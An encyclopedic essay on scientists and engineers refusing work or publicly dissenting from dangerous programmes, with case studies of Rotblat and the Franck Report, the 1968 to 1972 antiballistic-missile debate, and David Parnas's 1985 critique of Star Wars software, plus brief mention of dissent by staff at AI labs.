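# Researcher refusal and public technical dissent as a check on dangerous AI development

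## How refusal and dissent can affect a programme

When scientists and engineers conclude that a programme is dangerous, some decline to work on it, some resign, and some argue in public that it is unwise or cannot succeed. American physicists and computer scientists did these things over missile defence, first around 1969 and again from 1985. Employees of technology companies did them over military contracts from 2018. Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same in 2026.

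Researchers who refuse to work on a programme or publicly dissent from it are often among the few who understand what the sponsor is building, and the sponsor usually needs at least some of them to build it. It is hard to tell whether this gives them any real influence over the programme, because programmes shrink, stall and change course for many reasons unrelated to protest.

### Forms of dissent, and some neighbours

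*Refusal* means declining to do a particular piece of work, alone or with others, while staying in the job or the field. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to have anything to do with the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. A *boycott* is a joint public promise not to take a programme's money or not to work with an institution. It has to be public because a sponsor may never notice one professor who quietly doesn't apply for a grant. A *protest resignation* is leaving a post and saying publicly that the work is the reason.

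An *open letter* is a signed public statement, usually addressed to whoever has the power to decide. It shows how many people object and who they are, but it is easy to sign and fairly easy to ignore because it commits the signatories to nothing unless they also promise to do something. A *feasibility critique* is a technical argument that a programme cannot do what its sponsors say, or could never be trusted to do it. Its audience need not share the critic's morals or politics, since even a legislator who badly wants a weapon has a reason not to pay for one that won't work.

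Refusal and public dissent differ from whistleblowing, which means disclosing hidden facts, typically about misconduct. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes a whistleblower programme as an office that receives and investigates "tips", meaning information about wrongdoing. A researcher who turns down a contract, or who argues from published physics that a design must fail, may have no tip to give. Most whistleblower statutes impose strong penalties on employers who retaliate, including reinstatement and damages, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who has only refused or disagreed may well not be covered. Even for whistleblowers, speaking up harmed career prospects in between 43% and 57% of the 30 cases.

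Open letters and whistleblowing can overlap. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter about the freedom to disclose risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblower protection.

Some institutions, including the US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy, also run official "dissent channels" for staff who disagree with policy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to the leadership, which then has little duty to respond, from those that try to resolve it. Marchers and campaign groups outside the programme can sway voters, but unlike staff, they can't withhold work that the programme depends on.

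### Exit and voice

The usual terms for describing refusal and dissent come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee quits. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or organising. Loyalty makes it harder to leave.

Exit is a poor way to send a message. Managers can count the people who leave, but Levine points out in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that the count doesn't tell them why those people left or what would have kept them. Managers may even be glad to see them go, because a laboratory has less internal dissent once its most worried people have all resigned. Hirschman, quoted in the Washington Monthly, suggested that whoever runs a lazy monopoly may want to provide some opportunities for exit to those "whose voice might be uncomfortable".

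Hirschman later recalled that he had treated leaving (exit) as generally free unless loyalty was involved, and speaking out (voice) as taking time, effort and perhaps money. He thought this reasoning was sound for normal times, but said the wave of protest after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that times are not always normal.

Refusal and dissent also interact, because a manager has more reason to listen to a critic who could easily leave. Theorists disagree about how far this goes. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa disputes recent work that attributes power entirely to how easily people can leave, and argues that those who cannot easily leave have more reason to organise. A researcher with several job offers can credibly threaten to leave, but can also simply accept one, and the colleagues trying to organise then lose a member. Someone who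 resigns in protest tries to combine both effects by leaving and saying why, but can do so only once.

### How dissent could work

Researchers who refuse or dissent can affect a programme by withholding scarce labour, by depriving it of the approval of respected experts, or by giving legislators, courts and the public information they can act on.

Dissenters' influence depends on their *leverage*, which is how much a programme would lose if they stopped working or spoke out. The main limit on leverage is *replaceability*, which is how easily the sponsor can get the same work from other people, other firms or machines. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes early successes at AI companies partly to a shortage of replacements. Replaceability can differ between a team, a company and a government. An engineer may be essential to a team but not to the company, and a company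 may be unable to do the work without its AI staff while the government that hired it has two other bidders. A refusal can therefore succeed completely against an employer without affecting the programme.

Expert approval matters because most of the people who fund programmes cannot judge the engineering, so they ask whether those who can are in favour. When respected specialists publicly oppose a project, its sponsors can no longer cite their support. This works even if the critics would never have worked on the project, as with a retired professor who may still be highly respected. But if the profession is split, the sponsor can replace these critics too, by finding other respected experts who approve.

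Dissent can affect a programme by informing people who have formal power over it. A critic supplies a cost estimate, a failure mode or a good question to put to a witness, and a committee then cuts the budget or a judge issues an order. This works only if the critic has permission to speak and some body is both able and inclined to act. Secrecy removes that permission and often leaves no such body.

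### What would have happened anyway?

If scientists denounce a programme in the spring and it loses a third of its budget in the autumn, the dissent may have caused the cut, but so may a failed test, a treaty, a recession or a new minister. Solving this attribution problem requires asking what would have happened without the dissent, which nobody can observe directly.

If a programme changes after researchers dissent, the timing alone is weak evidence that the dissent caused the change. Records of what the decision-makers told each other are much stronger evidence. It also helps if a similar programme that met no protest can serve as a comparison, or if the sponsor gave up the specific thing the dissenters asked for, against its own interests. Testimony from the participants needs care, since organisers like to claim victories and officials like to deny that they were pressured, though a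 company sometimes does the opposite and presents a commercial retreat as an act of conscience. Dissent can also have effects that leave almost no trace, as when good people never apply for a job.

It is therefore worth keeping what happened apart from why. Five grades cover what happened:

1. **No change.** The work goes on as the sponsor planned.
2. **Changed terms.** The work goes on under new limits, rules or conditions.
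3. **One participant withdrew.** A company, university or laboratory leaves, and the sponsor may take the work elsewhere.
4. **Programme cut or delayed.**
5. **Programme stopped.**

Whether the dissenters deserve credit for an outcome is judged separately in each case and does not affect the grade. The grades also do not strictly rank outcomes by value, since a well-drafted condition on the whole programme could do more good than the departure of one minor contractor. Promises are easiest to make in the week of the protest, so a further test is *durability*: whether the concession still held five years later or, for more recent cases, whether it still holds.

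### Exit and voice in the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, started research on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that German scientists would build one first. In early 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, brought him to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos. Four decades later, Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In the autumn Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

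The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* calls Rotblat the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons. But his biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, considers the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, though "no less noble", and mentions that Chadwick saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool.

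Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 without making his reasons public. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that it was fabricated, and they conceded this, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and colleagues gave him a farewell party. He did not publish his reasons until 1985, so his departure did not serve as a protest at the time.

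He had little leverage either. Chadwick valued him enough to persuade Groves to admit him without British citizenship. But he says in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* that his main job was to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission. The biggest unsolved problem was the explosive lenses needed to compress the bomb's core evenly, which were outside his field. The work continued, and American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Japan on 6 and 9 August 1945. The grade is "no change", and attribution is unusually easy.

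A mass departure might have had a different effect. Rotblat believed that fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of his colleagues too. By his account, the reasons they gave for staying were curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the hope of saving American lives in the war with Japan, and worry about their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the work. He could not discuss his decision once he had announced it, so he had no chance to change anyone's mind.

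Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago instead tried to persuade the government, with no plan to stop work. On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck advised the government on how it should first use the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. It argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust such control required, and proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It added that the case for early use would be even weaker if control proved impossible, because the United States would do better to delay the start of the race and build up its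 lead.

The Franck committee's argument went to officials who already had other scientific advisers. The Interim Committee, the group of senior officials advising President Truman on the bomb, had a Scientific Panel made up of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Nuclear Museum, one purpose of the panel was to appease discontent among the project's scientists. On 16 June its members acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another, but wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Franck's committee could withhold its own approval but could not stop Oppenheimer from giving his. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel.

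The timing also shows how easily the Franck Report could have received undue credit. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* records that on 31 May, before Franck's committee existed, Lawrence had suggested a demonstration. The officials rejected it then because the bomb might be a dud, or the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. If Truman had ordered a demonstration in July, people today would probably credit the Franck Report with sparing Hiroshima, and that claim would be very hard to check.

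In early June Truman and his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had agreed to stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at the coming Potsdam conference. By 21 June the Interim Committee wanted Truman to mention there that a new weapon was on its way. The Chicago scientists may have had some part in this shift, since the Scientific Panel had recommended telling Russia, France and China, and Franck's committee had warned how deeply a surprise would shock the Russians. But the panel gave no source for its advice. The outcome is "no change" on the use of the bomb, which the scientists had written about, and at most "changed terms" on the side question of what to tell the Soviets.

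Franck and his colleagues could not take the matter to Congress or the newspapers. Their report was stamped SECRET and carried a warning about the Espionage Act, and the surviving original is number two of six copies. A military censor inked out one full sentence and changed the bomb's power from "a million" times that of a rocket bomb to "a thousand". The public first read the text in early 1946, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The scientists had predicted that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

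## The fight over antiballistic missiles, 1968–1972

The scientists who opposed missile defence in the late 1960s had two advantages over Franck's committee. They could argue in public, and the programme needed money that Congress could refuse. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Sentinel, a network of antiballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. He described it mainly as a limited defence against China, which had not yet tested a missile that could carry a warhead to the United States. He ruled out a full defence against the Soviet Union as unworkable at any price, and feared that trying to build one would only push the Soviets to add missiles.

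Sentinel needed radars, interceptors and computers to work together within minutes. Long-range radars would detect the incoming warheads, and a second radar at each base would track them and guide the interceptors. Spartan, an interceptor with a range of some 400 miles, would explode a nuclear warhead near the incoming ones above the atmosphere. Sprint, with a range of about 25 miles, would attack any that got through. Computers had to sort the radar echoes, predict each object's path, choose an interceptor and steer it while the attack was under way. Engineers call such software real-time because its answers are useless if they come late.

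### The physicists' argument

Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Cornell, had helped develop the atomic bomb and had advised the government on strategic weapons ever since. Advisers and officials inside the government had stopped two earlier ABM designs. When Bethe saw that they might lose this time, he decided to prepare scientists outside government for a public debate, and the Pentagon let him use some previously classified material. He and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published their case in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Stopping Sentinel* (1974) that the article was probably the most influential document in turning scientists against the ABM.

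Garwin and Bethe's argument relies on the lack of air resistance in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can therefore release metallic balloons, dummy warheads and clouds of chaff (thin metal strips that reflect radar), and Spartan's operators can't tell which objects are real warheads. During re-entry, air slows the light objects and exposes the warheads, but by then only Sprint can reach them. A Sprint base protects only its own surroundings, and the attacker can aim elsewhere or send more warheads than the base has interceptors. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can also black out the radars.

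If a decoy balloon costs less than the interceptor the defender wastes on it, the attacker can keep adding decoys until the defender runs out of interceptors. Buying more interceptors only postpones this, and a better interceptor doesn't help much unless the defender can also tell decoys from warheads.

One reply was that China's first missiles would be too crude to carry decoys. Time's *The ABM* calls this the usual presumption and quotes Bethe's answer that Chinese deployment would "probably be determined by our ABM system". China would have years to study that system before having to get past it.

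### Protest at the missile sites

Sentinel might have gone ahead anyway if the Pentagon had put the missiles in the countryside, as Spartan's range allowed. But John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and his deputy Daniel Fink chose sites in several metropolitan areas, and eight of the first ten areas the Army announced were near large cities. Primack and von Hippel could find only one rationale for this: to keep open the option of a thick defence later. Fink later said he would never have let it happen if he had foreseen the outcry.

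In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his local paper that the Army was considering a missile base in the western suburbs. He belonged to a group of Argonne scientists who had been discussing arms control over lunch for years. Some of them had no objection to a limited missile defence, but none saw any reason to keep nuclear warheads inside a metropolitan area. They studied the subject for two weeks, phoned the Sentinel command in Alabama with questions, and then called friends in the press. On 15 November Chicago newspapers ran two-inch headlines about missile sites.

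The Argonne physicists did not work on Sentinel, so they could not refuse to work on it, but they could explain it to the public. When a colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the base could be, the physicists told reporters that anyone could work out the distance from the Spartan missile's advertised range. At a briefing in December, the Army's Sentinel manager insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The physicists handed out maps of the sixty square miles that such an explosion would destroy, then quoted the statement in the government's own weapons handbook that accidents might happen. At a meeting in one suburb, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people present raised their hands against the site.

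Seattle's scientists played a supporting part by briefing the mayor and citizens' groups who wanted an old Army base for a park. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, one of the ABM's staunchest supporters, eventually helped persuade the Army to move that site. Residents of the new location objected too. Early in 1969, more than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts. Patrick Friel, a former Army research official who attended, wrote to Foster the next morning that if other towns reacted like this, Congress might well have to cancel the system.

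In February Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, halted work for a review. On 14 March President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile force, from a Soviet first strike.

This victory disappointed many of the scientists. Most considered the arms race a much greater danger than an accident in the suburbs, and they feared that Nixon had just made it easier to win support for an unnecessary weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (1969), a lobbying group founded after World War II, opposed the new plan within a week.

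### The MIT stoppage and the hearings

In December 1968, 50 senior professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement against the misuse of science. The *1968 MIT Faculty Statement* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 1968) said that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions". Faculty and students then called on researchers to stop work on 4 March 1969 and spend the day discussing what their research was for. Bethe spoke about the ABM that day.

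The stoppage was a very mild refusal. The Pentagon lost at most a day of some people's research, and participants were free to return to the same contracts on 5 March. The stoppage cannot have caused Laird to halt Sentinel, because he had already done so, and Nixon still announced Safeguard ten days after it. But it attracted wide press coverage and helped to establish the Union of Concerned Scientists as a lasting organisation.

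Congress meanwhile heard from scientists on both sides. Defense officials testified that the system would work, and sometimes cited independent experts who agreed. Bethe, though known as an opponent, gave the Senate a qualified view. He called the components "well designed", Time reported, and accepted that Sprints could protect Minuteman sites. A silo is much harder to destroy than a city, the defense can wait until the air has stripped away the decoys, and it succeeds if enough missiles survive to strike back. Part of the 1968 argument therefore did not apply to Safeguard.

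The critics also pointed out that an attacker could target the radars, which were far more fragile than the silos, and that nobody could test the whole system. They took care not to sound like opponents of defence in general. York, a former Pentagon research chief, began *York Testifies on ABM* (1969) by endorsing Nixon's aim of keeping the nuclear deterrent credible. Supporters answered that the Soviets were still building missiles and that engineers would solve the problems once the country had committed itself. Primack and von Hippel call the result a standoff, because the critics mostly discussed the technology and the supporters mostly discussed the threat.

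The critics' own calculations also came under attack in 1971, when the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body, labelled some of their testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". Three of the critics, including Jerome Wiesner, by then president of MIT, replied with a 26-page rebuttal, according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). Legislators who could not follow the mathematics now saw eminent people accuse each other of errors.

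### The programmers' argument

Daniel McCracken, who wrote programming textbooks, thought that computer professionals could not avoid responsibility for a system that depended on computers. In the summer of 1969 he published a letter asking others to join him. He wrote that he was not a pacifist but doubted that the computers could do the job. He compared the ABM to an airline reservation system that engineers test for five years on made-up data. The system must then serve its first 20 real customers, who arrive unannounced, in seven seconds without a single failure.

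By August about 150 computer professionals had issued a statement as Computer Professionals Against ABM. They warned that the system might fail, and that a programming error or a misread radar signal might make it fire when nobody was attacking. The warning time would be too short for a president to check. The group asked Congress to withhold its support, and was still campaigning when it issued *Organization of Computer Experts Calls ABM Project a Dangerous Mistake* (1971).

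J. C. R. Licklider, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, supplied much of the evidence in an essay for a 1969 book on the ABM decision. The builders of SAGE, an earlier computerised air-defence network, had underestimated the programming by 6,000 person-years when the world had only about 1,000 programmers. They had expected to copy the finished software from base to base, but each base needed its own. An early-warning radar system had once reported the moon as incoming missiles. Licklider argued that every large program contains errors, and that engineers get them under control by repeatedly running the whole system in conditions where mistakes are tolerable and fixing what breaks. An ABM system could not be tested this way, because its first full use would be in a nuclear war.

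Licklider acknowledged that the Polaris submarine missile and the Apollo spacecraft had good records, but their crews could test them far more realistically, and their tasks stayed much the same. He also suspected that hiring more programmers would not help beyond a certain point, and put the limit for complex software at perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 instructions a month. At that rate, an ABM system of ten million instructions, the size he used as an illustration, would take roughly 40 to 80 years, though he did not make this calculation and both figures were loose guesses. The Army got enough software running to open a site in 1975, but no attack ever tested it.

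Slayton's *Arguments that Count* examines why physicists got a hearing sooner than computer experts. According to a summary by her publisher, Penguin Random House, the government's elite science advisers had no way to analyse the risks of computers, so they used physics to assess radars and missiles. Advisers could speak about software risk with the same authority only decades later, once computing had become an established science. Licklider partly conceded this lack of authority in 1969. He thought authoritative data on overruns might be impossible to assemble, and hoped to give decision-makers a "subjective appreciation" of the difficulties.

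Access to government also mattered. Bethe had advised governments for two decades, while McCracken was writing to a trade magazine. The critics who testified did tell Congress that Safeguard was too complex and impossible to test. But according to a Physics World review of Slayton's book, such arguments began to register with an administration only in 1985, when the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a later missile-defence programme.

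### The Senate votes and the treaty

Congress had rarely challenged a major weapon on its merits. In June 1969 the Canadian ambassador reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7, and that the losing side would file a minority report. Most commentators could not remember this happening with a major defence system before, according to the University of Toronto's *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*. Roll calls in Voteview, an archive of congressional votes, show how far the full Senate had moved in a year.

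| Date | What the amendment would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Barred ABM construction money until July 1969 | 34 | 52 |
| 6 August 1969 | Barred all Safeguard money, including research | 11 | 89 |
| 6 August 1969 | Barred all Safeguard money, but allowed research on other ABM systems | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allowed research but barred deployment | 49 | 51 |
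| 12 August 1970 | Removed $322.2 million for more Safeguard sites | 47 | 52 |

The tie came about because Safeguard's opponents needed the vote of Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine. She would not vote for any Safeguard money, and the main opposition plan, by Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart, allowed research on the system. Cooper and Hart's allies persuaded her to propose a version that they could all support, and it got 50 votes. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it. Many accounts credit him with breaking the tie, but Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* points out that an amendment needs a majority, so this one had already failed. The Cooper-Hart amendment then lost by two votes, according to Voteview.

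The opponents lost all these votes, but the administration had to keep its requests small. In 1969 it asked for only two sites and promised that more would depend on showing that the technology worked. When it asked for more in 1970, the Armed Services Committee approved two more Minuteman sites and refused four that were meant mainly to counter China. In 1971 the committee also refused a site to defend Washington.

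In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites and 200 interceptors in all. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The United States kept its site in North Dakota, which became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut it down in 1976.

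### How much the dissent explains

The scientists' strongest claim to credit is for the end of Sentinel. A Defense Department study of newspaper editorials found that papers which had supported Sentinel began to turn against it when the Chicago protest started, "led by a group of nuclear physicists". The department had no reason to flatter its critics. Around Boston, however, ordinary residents led the opposition from the start, because the politically active scientists were busy in Washington. Suburbs might well have opposed Sentinel without the physicists, though probably later and with weaker answers to the Army. Pressure from voters at home moved politicians such as Jackson.

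Safeguard is harder to explain. Its cost counted against it, but cost was also half of the physicists' argument, so their influence is difficult to separate from concern about cost. Distrust of the government over Vietnam made senators and the public more willing to believe the critics. Democratic senators could also oppose Nixon's ABM more comfortably than Lyndon Johnson's, which may explain some of the shift in the Senate after June 1968.

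Nixon's officials told senators that Safeguard was a bargaining chip, and in 1970 they showed undecided senators a telegram in which the chief American negotiator called ABM expansion essential to the talks. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* quotes a Pentagon official who called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement. By that account, the treaty owed more to the programme than to its opponents. But Laird testified that he had accepted the treaty because, after more than three years of trying, he no longer expected Congress to fund the full system. He may have been trying to win hawks over to the deal, but the admission was damaging coming from the man who had promoted Safeguard. Most likely, the critics and suburban opponents made a national system politically unsustainable, and the treaty turned the domestic stalemate into a binding limit.

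The grade is "programme cut or delayed". Nixon's plan for twelve sites had shrunk to two by 1972. Deployment stopped in 1976, but by then the treaty had left only one site to close, and the dissenters' part in closing it was indirect. They achieved the cut almost entirely by speaking out. The Pentagon ran short of votes for Safeguard in Congress, though it always had enough physicists and programmers to build it. The treaty's limit lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, but it allowed laboratories to continue research on missile defence.

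## David Parnas and the software for Star Wars, 1985–1988

The programmers' objection of 1969 came up again in a much bigger dispute over missile defense. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles during the few minutes while the rockets burned, the 20 to 30 minutes while warheads and decoys coasted through space, and the final seconds of re-entry. Many of the sensors and weapons would be in orbit. As with Sentinel, software would have to track the targets, pick out the warheads and direct the weapons, but now from launch to re-entry. The Pentagon called this job battle management.

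### A consultant resigns

David Parnas was an unlikely opponent of Star Wars. He was a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, but he was an American citizen with secret clearances and had worked with the US Navy since 1971. His first job there was to review a new computer design. He thought it so inept that he joined Navy scientists in a campaign of several years to have it cancelled. He later led a project to rewrite the software of a Navy attack aircraft.

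The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran SDI, approached David Parnas in May 1985. In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, Parnas (1988) recalled that it offered him $1,000 a day to sit on a nine-member panel on battle-management computing. The panel was to recommend research that would solve the computing problems. Parnas made up his mind after the first meeting and resigned on 28 June. Two weeks later, the New York Times reported his resignation in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985).

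Parnas resigned in protest, but from a part-time post, and he kept his professorship and his consulting work for the Navy. He told an interviewer in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987) that he had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised when he didn't. He knew he had little leverage as a worker. His letter predicted that the office would easily find software experts who disagreed with him, and the rest of the panel carried on without him.

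Parnas made his argument in eight short essays, which he attached to his letter and published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He left politics out of them. He stressed that, unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had never objected to defence work, and that his conclusions came from features specific to this project.

### Errors that nobody can rule out

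His first premise concerns why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Traditional engineers mostly deal with continuous quantities such as weight or voltage, where a small change in input produces a small change in output. If a beam holds at ten tonnes and at twelve, it will hold at eleven, and thicker steel adds a safety margin. A program moves between discrete states, so its behaviour in one state may reveal nothing about its behaviour in the next, and extra code doesn't add a safety margin as thicker steel does.

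Computer chips have discrete states too, but engineers build them largely from many copies of small circuits and can test each circuit completely. Large programs have far more states and little repetition. Programmers can divide the work into small modules and check each one, but Parnas pointed out that surprises come from how the modules interact. Licklider had already warned in 1969 that every large program contains errors, and Parnas added a reason to think better technology would not change that.

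Parnas's former colleagues on the panel, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. In *Summer Study 1985*, they too accepted that software of this size was bound to contain errors, and they expected no breakthrough that would produce "10 million lines of error-free code". They wanted a system that could keep working despite its errors.

Defenders of SDI said that such a system already existed. Parnas and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 3 December. According to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), Buchsbaum told the senators that the telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas answered that people use the network constantly, and that it does not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

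John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, wrote in draft notes called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that AT&T's program for electronic switching was about as long as SDI's would be, and that it had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it from end to end. But some of the people who designed and maintained AT&T's switches later told Congress that even after rigorous tests, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, and that new software starts out with about one error in every thousand lines.

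### An attack that nobody can specify

Programmers writing software to aim weapons have to make assumptions about the targets. Those assumptions determine how the software recognises a missile, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. Soviet designers would keep the details of their missiles secret and could change some of them on the day of the attack. Parnas expected this to cause "subtle but fatal errors".

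The programmers would not know which equipment would still be working, because the attacker would try to destroy satellites and disrupt communications. Parnas had seen software keep running through partial failures only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack. Engineers also usually calculate the heaviest load in advance to guarantee that a real-time program will meet its deadlines, but here the enemy would choose the load.

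McCarthy used the uncertainty about SDI's design to argue against the critics. Nobody had yet chosen its sensors or weapons, so in his view the computing requirements were "completely unknown" and the figure of ten million instructions was as good or bad as any other. That is a fair point about size, but Parnas said that his argument did not depend on size. The Pentagon would also still have had to guess at Soviet tactics after choosing all its own hardware.

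The same weakness appeared again years later in a dispute that Bowyer (2002) describes in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, over whether the contractor TRW had exaggerated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A team that reviewed the allegations concluded that the programs worked properly, provided that the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was correct.

### Testing without a war

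Like Licklider, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, and he added that nobody could repair it in use. When programmers make even a minor change to a military aircraft's software, they test it on the ground and then in flights that closely imitate battle. Errors still appear in combat, and programmers then fix them. Parnas wrote that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships, and that debugging notes could be found on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers would have no chance to make such repairs in a war that might be over in half an hour.

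Commander James Offutt, the official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. He said the research was meant to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. McCarthy also wanted simulations that were more demanding than the real attack was likely to be. But the people who write a simulation have to guess at the attack too. If nobody on the American side has thought of a particular Soviet trick, it will be missing from both the software and the test.

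The Eastport Study Group had a better answer, which began by severely criticizing the existing plans. SDI's contractors had designed systems around the sensors and weapons and left the software to be added later, for less than 5% of the total cost. The group, largely in agreement with Parnas, considered these designs infeasible because they needed excessively sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately.

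The group proposed a decentralised system instead. Satellites would form small battle groups, each able to fight without detailed instructions, under loose supervision that resembled a military chain of command. Without close coordination, two satellites would sometimes shoot at the same missile. The group's preliminary analysis and simulations suggested that if each satellite chose its own targets while the rockets were still burning, the defence would need only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated one. The group thought it well worth buying the extra weapons to keep the software simple.

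The main benefit was in testing, where the group reasoned by analogy with America's nuclear missiles. Nobody can rehearse a full nuclear strike, but if a missile lands on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect a similar proportion of hits in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. In the same way, the group argued, engineers could test each battle group separately and infer that the whole system would work. Different companies would build different parts, so a mistake in one would be unlikely to recur in all.

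The inference holds only if failures are independent, and decentralisation makes them only partly so. It can stop a crash in one battle group from spreading to the next. But all the battle groups would face the same attack, and a decoy that fooled one might fool the rest, even if different companies had written their software, because those companies would have worked from the same intelligence about Soviet weapons. Testing a battle group also requires guessing what decoys the Soviets would use, which testing an American missile does not. The study group admitted that some coordination had to remain. A good defence would track warheads in mid-flight to prevent too many from reaching any one area, and the study group saw no way to test that software except by simulation. Parnas told the senators that his criticism applied to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones.

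The two sides also met in 1985 in a public debate at MIT. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist, faced Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as a large program that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, but a president cannot call Moscow and ask for a delay. Bowyer, who later taught with recordings of the debate, summarizes it, in what he admits is an oversimplification, as Parnas arguing "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." He thought that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. That may be a fair judgment of the debate, but it is a little unfair to the panel, which devoted a chapter of its report to simulation and testing.

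### Proofs, AI and automatic programming

Several of the essays deal with techniques that might have rescued the project, the most ordinary of which was better software engineering. In 1977 the Navy had asked Parnas to show that academic methods worked on a real aircraft program. The job was supposed to take two to four years and was still going on in 1985. He concluded that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. He also concluded that they worked best for people who had built something similar before, which nobody had done in the case of SDI.

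Artificial intelligence then often meant programs built from rules of thumb. Researchers asked human experts how they solved a problem, wrote down the rules, and added another whenever the program got a case wrong. Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones because nobody could predict when they would fail. He also asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since the researchers would need such an expert to supply the rules.

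Automatic programming meant having a computer write a program from a description of what it should do, so it couldn't help if nobody could write a description they trusted. Mathematical proof has a similar limit, since it shows only that a program matches its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen also covered programs of well under 500 lines, and none dealt realistically with damaged hardware. Better tools than those of 1985 could reduce these last two limits, but the missing specification was a more lasting problem because it came from ignorance about the enemy.

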